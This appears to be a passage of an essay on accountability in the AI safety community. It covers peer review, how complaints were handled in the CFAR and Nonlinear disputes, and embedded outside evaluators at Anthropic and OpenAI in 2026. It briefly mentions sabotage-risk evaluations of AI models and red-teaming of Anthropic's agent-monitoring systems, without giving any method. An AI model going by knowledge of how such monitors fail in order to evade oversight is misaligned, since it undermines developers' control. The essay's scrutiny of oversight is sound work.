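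Peer review is less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. One committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Hiding authors' names seems to help. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin found in 2017 that conference reviewers who could see the names were considerably more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and leading institutions.

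Peer review may help a community worried about insularity mainly by letting an editor send a paper to someone who has no friends in common with its authors. A forum could do the same by paying outside specialists to review its most influential posts. Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI worked roughly this way, though MIRI did not change course.

### Complaints about people

Handling complaints badly is more serious than arguing badly on a forum, because it can leave somebody in danger or ruin an innocent person's reputation. In both of the best-known disputes, people with ties to those involved had to decide what had happened.

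Some of the reports about Brent Dill, the leader of Black Lotus, reached the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) before they became public. CFAR relied on a small volunteer panel of former workshop participants to look into disputes, and the panel did not exclude him. In September 2018, former partners published accounts accusing him of abuse. CFAR then barred him from its events and acknowledged in a statement, "CFAR's Mistakes Regarding Brent", that it had handled the earlier information badly.

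The accounts remain allegations, but CFAR's admission concerns its own conduct. In this case, public accusations achieved what the private procedure had not. Volunteers who belong to a community will often know the accused person or his friends, and they cannot compel anyone to give evidence. People who fear him may tell the volunteers only part of the story. A decision to do nothing can also reassure others, who assume someone has investigated properly.

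Nonlinear was a small organisation that helped to start AI safety projects. The Nonlinear dispute began on 7 September 2023, when Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, published a long post about the experiences of two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the founders, Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz. They said that Nonlinear had paid them very little beyond their expenses and discouraged them from spending time with outsiders, and that they feared retaliation if they spoke. Pace paid each of them $5,000 for their help and the risk they had taken.

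Nonlinear had asked Pace to wait another week while it gathered evidence, and Spartz had threatened to sue him for libel if he did not. Pace published anyway. He had promised his sources that he would not delay, and he thought the threat supported their fears.

In December, Nonlinear published a detailed reply with a long appendix of messages and other records. Nonlinear denied mistreating or isolating the two women and accused Pace of spreading falsehoods. It valued Chloe's pay, including housing, food and travel, at about $70,000 a year. Alice had complained that she went without vegan food while ill, and Nonlinear produced messages that it said showed people offering and fetching her food. Readers disagreed about how much of the original account the reply refuted, and some thought its tone confirmed the complaints.

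A writer known as TracingWoodgrains argued that a responsible newspaper would have looked at Nonlinear's evidence before publishing. This criticism is reasonable whether or not the accusations were true, because an accusation usually spreads further than a correction published three months later. Pace's defenders could answer that delay gives a powerful employer more time to pressure frightened witnesses. A fixed period for reply, announced at the start, would have partly addressed both concerns.

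Pace gathered the evidence, judged it and published the result on a site his employer runs. He was open about this, and he did work nobody else had taken on. But Nonlinear could appeal only to the site's readers, who had to sort through hundreds of pages in their spare time. Pace may have moved too quickly to be fair to the accused, whereas CFAR's panel seems to have taken too long to protect possible victims. A paid investigator from outside the community could have reduced both risks, though small organisations may struggle to afford one.

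### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive an AI model shortly before its release, after the company had made most of the decisions about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

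In September, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators among Anthropic's staff, much as bank regulators work inside some large banks. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. But in October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

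Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work under the new arrangement. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms.

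| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company laptops and internal tools | Its risk assessments, and its opinion of any redactions | No veto, but it can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports, including the limits of its work | It can request redactions of confidential information |
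| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | A report on released models only | It approves staff, decides on extra access and can request redactions |

The terms at OpenAI fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

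Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal, because an engineer's warning that a safety test is worthless may not appear in any document. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

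Transluce's full findings, including those on unreleased models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors will therefore hear about possible dangers from someone other than the chief executive. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 could not rely on having such a source. The public, however, will not learn about the models that worry employees most.

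### What the first inspection found

METR has already published results from its work at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The resulting estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

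Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything not already public, which was a broader power than the October announcement suggested. METR had begun work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

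Redactions had been a much smaller problem earlier that year, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic made five redactions, and METR thought that none of the hidden passages would have greatly improved the public's understanding. The difference in subject probably explains much of the change. A company can discuss a model's behaviour without revealing how it builds models, but evidence about how fast it is improving them is itself a trade secret. Redaction is therefore likely to be heaviest on how close a company is to AI that improves itself, which many people consider the most important question.

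METR was free to state its conclusions, and it partly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and acknowledged that it could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, but outsiders could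 not have discovered it without seeing the private report.

Earlier in the year, a METR employee with access to some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents spent three weeks attacking them and found several new vulnerabilities. It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators will make either company delay or abandon a model.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it used free computing credits, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

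Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it chose in September as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, so the two companies have a business relationship to protect. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive without that money, but the managers who will run the evaluation and write its reports might lose their jobs.

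Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, so its role is less like an inspector's. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal suggests some independence.

Evaluators who take no payment from a company may still have friends who work there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal ties to the company. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived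 with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

METR began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. When METR began, few people outside this network had the skills to test advanced AI for dangerous behaviour, so some overlap was hard to avoid.

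METR's November findings, published after Gyges wrote, are some evidence against the claim that METR could not act as a check. An evaluator that wanted only to please its friends would not have announced that those friends had redacted most of its best evidence. But telling Anthropic that it may have crossed an early-warning threshold is easier than telling it to stop training a model, which METR has not yet had to do in public.

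Friendship could make an evaluator too lenient, but shared beliefs could also make it too alarmed. Many people in METR's network think advanced AI may be catastrophic, and Anthropic's leaders say so too. An accelerationist might therefore distrust METR's estimates for the opposite reason to Gyges. Shared beliefs could also create shared blind spots. If evaluators and lab staff learned from the same essays what a dangerous model would look like, they may look for the same signs and miss the same ones. Changing METR's office and its staff's social circle would not solve either problem.

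The companies could deal with this by giving the same evidence to teams from different backgrounds and asking each for its conclusions before the teams talk. Anthropic has some of this variety, since it also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and has begun discussions with Hugging Face. Researchers from AI ethics or aviation safety would add more. If a team that fears extinction and a team that doubts it both concluded that a model was too dangerous to train further, executives would find it harder to dismiss the warning as the product of one community's assumptions.
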